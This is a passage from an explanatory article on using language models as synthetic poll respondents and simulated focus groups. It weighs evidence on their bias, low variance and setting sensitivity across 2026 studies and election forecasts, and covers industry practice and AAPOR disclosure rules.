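where n is the number of respondents. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. Suppose people rate a politician at 50 out of 100 on average, with an SD of 30, while a model's answers average 53, with an SD of 12. (This SD ratio of 0.40 is about what Bisbee and colleagues found for ChatGPT.) The model's average also has a bias of 3 points, which the margin of error leaves out:

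typical error = √(bias² + SD² ÷ n).

| Respondents | Margin of error, people | Margin of error, model | Typical error, people | Typical error, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

With 1,000 synthetic respondents, the analyst would report a rating of 53, plus or minus 0.7, when the true figure is 50. Generating 10,000 would shrink the margin to 0.2 but leave the 3-point error, because all the respondents share the same model's bias. A hundred real interviews also have a typical error of 3 points, so in this example no number of synthetic respondents would give a more accurate estimate than a hundred people.

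Low variance also makes differences between groups look more certain than they are. A significance test divides the difference between two groups by its standard error, so an SD ratio of 0.40 has the same effect on certainty as interviewing 6.25 times as many people. In the data of Bisbee and colleagues, regression coefficients were also often wrong or even had the wrong sign. Yes-or-no questions are a partial exception because their total variance depends only on the share who say yes, so a model that gets the share right also gets the standard error right. If the share is biased, though, adding respondents doesn't remove the bias.

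In Verasight's June 2026 study of digital twins, increasing the number of synthetic respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 percentage points. If chance had caused all of the error, it would have fallen to about 2.2 points.

### Much-polled and little-polled questions

Although it sells surveys of real people, Verasight put considerable effort into making this synthetic one work. The researchers took 1,000 adult citizens from census data and used about 15,000 real interviews to estimate each one's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits. GPT-5.4 then gave the probability of each answer to 16 questions. These are some of the average errors, in percentage points:

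| Question | Error |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress, by party | 1.8 |
| Approval of Donald Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Likelihood of voting for a third party | 10.1 |
| The federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The first two errors are close to what a second poll of 1,000 people would produce by chance. Pollsters have published thousands of results on Trump's approval, and according to Verasight, party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in both answers. A simple regression could therefore also predict them well, so these are the questions where pollsters least need synthetic respondents. The American operation in Venezuela took place after the model's training ended, so the training data contained nothing about it.

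Verasight's other tests had similar results. An earlier one with GPT-5.2 covered 52 questions, mostly on subjects such as health care, education and technology, and had an average error of 14.5 points. In the first test, Morris asked about limiting local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes. Among real people, 28% were in favour, 43% were against and 29% didn't know. The best model produced 59%, 41% and 0%. Even excluding the people who didn't know, only 39% of real people were in favour, compared with the model's 59%.

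The June study also complicates the evidence that models exaggerate party differences. Its synthetic Democrats were not left-leaning enough and its Republicans not right-leaning enough, and the average error within a party was 12 to 14 points. The question format may explain the difference, because Morris had asked for each persona's most likely answer, which tends to turn a leaning into unanimity, whereas the June study asked for probabilities. The personas may also have contributed, because the researchers estimated party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, which could produce too many Democrats who voted for Trump. Either way, a client can't assume they know whether a synthetic poll overstates or understates party gaps.

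### The 2026 midterm elections

Most tests use surveys or elections whose results may be in a model's training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* avoids this problem by using forecasts made five weeks before the vote. The researchers drew 1,000 personas for each of 14 states, in proportions that matched the 2024 results, and read the probability of each persona's vote from OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. They then checked the forecasts and polling averages from the same day against preliminary results.

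| | Synthetic forecast | Polling average |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error is a root-mean-square error, so its square is the sum of the squared average lean and the variance of the errors across states. Without the lean, the typical error is about 6.0 points for the synthetic forecast and 5.1 for the polls. Both leaned in the same direction, but the polls leaned less, which accounts for about two-thirds of their advantage in squared error. The polls were only slightly better at predicting differences between states. Fourteen races in a single election are also too few to establish how large the gap usually is. Synthetic polls may still be useful for forecasting, but this result gives a campaign no reason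 to prefer them.

The synthetic voters mostly got the direction of differences between demographic groups right but made the differences too small. Verasight found the largest errors among young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. For many of these people, party or past vote is a weak predictor of vote choice, which again suggests that the model depends on those two traits.

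An academic simulation of the same midterms erred in the opposite direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave their personas life stories, memories of political events and, in some cases, news to read. The model then worked through whether each persona would vote and for whom. These personas produced a more Democratic national House estimate than personas made only from demographic facts. That shift was towards the polling average but overshot it, giving the Democrats a lead of 18.7 points when the average was 8.7. If the House polls underestimated Democrats by as much as the Senate polls did, the simulated lead was still about six points too large.

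The two projects used different models, personas and races, so nobody can tell which difference reversed the error. A pollster therefore can't correct the next synthetic poll by subtracting a known left-wing or right-wing lean.

### Asking a model for the result directly

Personas may be unnecessary if a model can state public opinion directly. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) used a public dataset that Cen and other researchers had collected by questioning models almost daily during the 2024 presidential campaign. Each model had to predict what percentage of voters would view Kamala Harris or Donald Trump favourably in an exit poll. Parikh and colleagues compared the predictions with five good polls from July to October.

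All nine models in the comparison overestimated Harris's favourability. The median prediction was around 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and two versions of GPT-4 gave figures above 80%. Errors for Trump were smaller, and their direction depended on which poll served as the benchmark. Internet access made the models' predictions change more often but did not make them more accurate.

Many models repeated the same prediction for days, and GPT-4o never changed its prediction for Trump. Campaigns usually want to know whether something moved opinion last week, and a prediction that never changes can't show that, even if it is close to the truth on average.

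The comparison is somewhat rough, because the models predicted an exit poll of people who had voted, while some of the benchmark polls interviewed all adults. The models are also two years old. But the difference between voters and adults can't plausibly explain a figure above 80% when the country was evenly divided about the candidate. Parikh and colleagues recommend correcting models' predictions with past polls and combining them with current ones.

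### How the settings change the conclusion

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins measured how much a result depends on choices that a researcher could reasonably make either way. The first experiment simulated 85 real people who had answered questions about whether the world is just and about their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Cummins created 252 versions of the study by combining nine models with different temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, amounts of demographic detail and ways of grouping the questions.

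Among the real people, the two attitudes had a correlation of 0.26. Across the synthetic versions, it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a strong link in either direction, or none. With GPT-3.5, detailed personas and one question per call, changing only the temperature gave these results:

| Temperature | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.24 | −0.18 |

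Some of this fluctuation is chance, since a correlation among 85 respondents can easily shift by 0.1. The human correlation is uncertain too. When Cummins split the real people in half, the two halves' correlations typically differed by 0.24, only slightly less than the synthetic samples' typical error of 0.26.

The second experiment, which is harder to dismiss, used 500 people and repeated a well-known part of the original silicon sampling study. That part tested whether eleven survey answers were as strongly linked in GPT-3's data as in people's. The original pattern of links had a correlation of 0.72 with the human pattern. Of the 66 versions that Cummins tried, 53 produced enough usable answers, and their correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The best version used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5. The same model and temperature with full personas had done worse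 than most versions in the first experiment, so a setting that works for one question may fail for another.

A researcher with some human data could look for the best settings first. Cummins tested this by choosing the settings that worked best on half of the people and trying them on the other half. In the larger experiment they held up fairly well, falling from 0.88 to 0.80. In the small one, they matched the human correlation to within 0.003 on the first half but missed it by 0.38 on the second. Settings chosen on a small sample can therefore match that sample almost exactly and still fail on other people.

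### Who uses synthetic voters and who refuses them

Companies already publish generated answers as survey results. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) describes a maternal health survey that the company Aaru produced for the organisation Heartland Forward without interviewing any Americans. Axios reported from the survey that 88% of Americans saw maternal mortality as a serious problem and that 43.6% knew the United States had a higher rate than similar countries. The survey company Qualtrics lets clients combine human and synthetic panels, and Simile, which builds systems for predicting human behaviour, raised $100 million in February 2026.

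Ipsos, one of the largest polling companies, experimented with AI personas during the 2024 British general election. Research Live's *A new lens* reports that Ipsos was interested in undecided voters in closely fought constituencies. Ipsos' *Marginal Moments* says that after reading statements by local candidates, four out of five personas preferred a candidate from a party they had not favoured before. Real voters rarely change their minds so easily, and a model that has just read a persuasive text may only be responding to the most recent text in its prompt. Ipsos warned that the personas couldn't fully replicate people, and thought they were most useful for early creative work.

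FiftyPlusOne, a website that averages American polls, refuses any survey that includes AI-generated respondents, even alongside real ones. It objects first on principle, because polling means asking people what they think, while a simulation predicts what they would say. G. Elliott Morris, who also worked on the Verasight tests, probably wrote the post explaining the policy, so the policy isn't an independent judgement of the evidence.

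The second reason is statistical. A polling average is more accurate than a single poll because different pollsters make partly different mistakes. Suppose each poll has a typical error of 3 points and the errors of any two polls have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of an average of k polls is

3 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k).

Averaging nine polls that each have an error of 3 points reduces the error to 1 point if their errors are unrelated. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.8, the error falls only to 2.7 points. That value of ρ is invented, but it is plausible for simulations that use similar models and the same old polls. Adding many such simulations to a polling average could make the average less accurate, because they would outweigh the real interviews. And if pollsters feed synthetic results into new models, errors can pass from one model to the next without anyone interviewing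 the public.

### Simulated focus groups in political parties

Parties also use focus groups, in which a small number of voters discuss a subject with a moderator. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for when a party may simulate one, based first on the group's purpose. If a party wants to learn how voters form and defend their views in conversation, the rules always require human participants, because simulated ones tend to agree with one another, drift out of character and leave out minority views.

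Simulation is more acceptable for testing messages, but the rules get stricter as mistakes become more serious. A party can use a model with simple personas for internal brainstorming. If the results guide a decision, the personas should draw on real data, preferably with a human check. For expensive or hard-to-reverse steps, such as advertising and voter targeting, a party may use a simulation to choose what to test, but not to justify going ahead.

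The paper illustrates this with an invented party that has three campaign messages. In the simulation, message A does best and message C attracts little interest. Real swing voters then respond most strongly to message B and raise doubts about A that did not appear in the simulation. The example also shows a weakness in the rules, because the party never shows message C to anyone. Discarding messages can do harm even when it happens early and inside the party, since a good message that does badly in the simulation never reaches voters. Including one or two of the discarded messages in the live groups would show how often this happens, at little extra cost.

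Novelli and colleagues describe a political risk in addition to the methodological one. Simulations are so cheap that a faction could run them repeatedly until one supports its position. Cummins's results suggest it wouldn't need many attempts.

### Missing minorities and false agreement

The people a synthetic sample omits can matter a great deal in politics. In an interview for Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), Novelli says that models imitate average behaviour well but not outliers, who may influence other voters and shift opinion. Cummins considers it especially dangerous to simulate hard-to-reach groups, although this is a common argument for the method. If no settings work reliably for people who are well represented in the training text, it is unlikely that any will work for people who aren't. The sample would then appear to include a minority while attributing to it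 opinions that its members had not expressed.

The opposite error is to see agreement that doesn't exist. This is a risk because synthetic samples can make an answer look nearly universal, as Smith found at Pew. A party might adopt a policy on that basis and discover the opposition only after announcing it. Novelli and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with simulated focus groups in which participants soon ran out of new opinions and kept repeating the same ones, so more sessions would only have strengthened the impression of consensus.

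Such answers are hard to recognise as wrong. Campaigns & Elections' *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion piece by Allen Porter, describes a hypothetical campaign manager who, the morning after a debate, asks a model what undecided voters think. The model produces a sensible account of which arguments worked, though no voter has said anything. The manager cannot tell from the text whether it describes this debate or debates in general.

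The damage could spread beyond one campaign. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, tells Karpas that politicians who learn about public opinion from AI may repeat it to voters, and so shape what people believe their fellow citizens think. Novelli and colleagues also fear that parties that rely on simulations for several elections will lose the skill of listening to voters. Nobody has yet measured either effect.

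### The case for synthetic respondents

Supporters argue that the alternative to a synthetic poll is often no poll. Gong and colleagues point to candidates, officials and local governments that can't afford interviews. Models are also cheap and don't tire of long questionnaires. The point about cost is fair, but the same study tested national groups on national policies. A town council would want to know about its own bus routes, and Verasight found the largest errors on subjects that are rarely polled.

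Harvard's Ash Center made a related argument in 2024, based on experiments with GPT-3.5. An analyst could ask about ever narrower groups, such as married, retirement-age men in rural Illinois who had no college degree and lost a job in the last recession. The model will answer, but each added condition makes the group rarer, and models do worst on rare groups.

Using synthetic respondents to test a questionnaire before real people see it is much easier to defend. Ricottone, in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, notes that they can find broken skip patterns, instructions that send someone to the wrong next question. Morris likewise accepts them for finding bugs in software. Low variance is still a nuisance here, because a model that almost never answers "not at all interested" will rarely reach the follow-up questions for uninterested people. A tester should therefore add some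 random answers to cover every route.

There is also good evidence for predicting average effects. Cummins cites a study by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 simulated 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results and were at least as accurate as human forecasts. An effect is a difference between two averages, so a bias of the same size in both groups cancels out:

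(true average 1 + bias) − (true average 2 + bias) = true average 1 − true average 2.

This makes the method better suited to ranking five campaign messages than to measuring how popular any of them is. But the predicted effects were too large and had to be scaled down. Dividing them by the spread of the generated answers, which is low, would inflate them further, as happened with the gift experiment in GPT-3.5.

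Finally, a pollster can use a model alongside real interviews. One standard approach is to generate an answer for everyone in the population file and then correct the average by the gap between real and generated answers among the people interviewed. The interviews remove the bias, and the model reduces the random error. If r is the correlation between real and generated answers, and the analyst scales the generated answers in the best way, n interviews become as precise as

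n ÷ (1 − r²)

interviews. With the correlation of 0.28 that Suchecki and Florès found for Gemini, 1,000 interviews would be worth 1,085. An ordinary regression on the same personal attributes, with its correlation of 0.44, would make them worth 1,240. Supplementing human data is therefore safe when done this way, but on questions like these the model adds little.

### What to check and what to disclose

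Cummins advises researchers to write down, before generating anything, what the sample is for, which human data will serve as the benchmark and how close a match is good enough. They should then run the study with a range of reasonable settings and publish all the results. Researchers who use human data to help choose the settings should test those settings against different human data.

The checks should match the intended use:

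- For a percentage or an average, compare it with real answers to questions of similar prominence. A good match on Trump's approval says little about zoning.
- For a claim about division or consensus, compare the spread of answers within groups as well as in total, and look for people who say they don't know.
- For a comparison between groups, check each group separately, because errors can cancel in the total.
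- For a claim that one opinion or trait goes with another, compare the correlations with those in human data.
- For a claim that opinion has changed, check that the model would have registered earlier changes.

Publications should not report the usual margin of error for a synthetic sample, because it measures only how much the result would vary if the same model answered again.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, has begun to write such rules. Its *Code of Ethics* (2026) defines respondents as human beings and distinguishes them from generated responses. In a March draft, *Proposed Code for member review* (2026), AAPOR said that researchers shouldn't use words such as "poll" and "survey" for AI-generated data. In the disclosure rules in its *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026), AAPOR asks researchers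 to identify AI-generated responses, explain how they created them, acknowledge the limitations of any AI tools and report how many human responses an estimate rests on. That number would have been the most important disclosure for readers of the maternal health survey.

A useful disclosure would also name the model and its version, the date, the temperature or reasoning effort, the full prompt and the source of the personas, because the studies above show that each of these can change the result. Personas based on real participants raise a question of consent. The Insights Association's *Code in Action*, guidance for the market research industry, notes that people who answered one survey may not expect a company to use their answers to build simulated respondents, and advises researchers to tell them about this use in plain terms.
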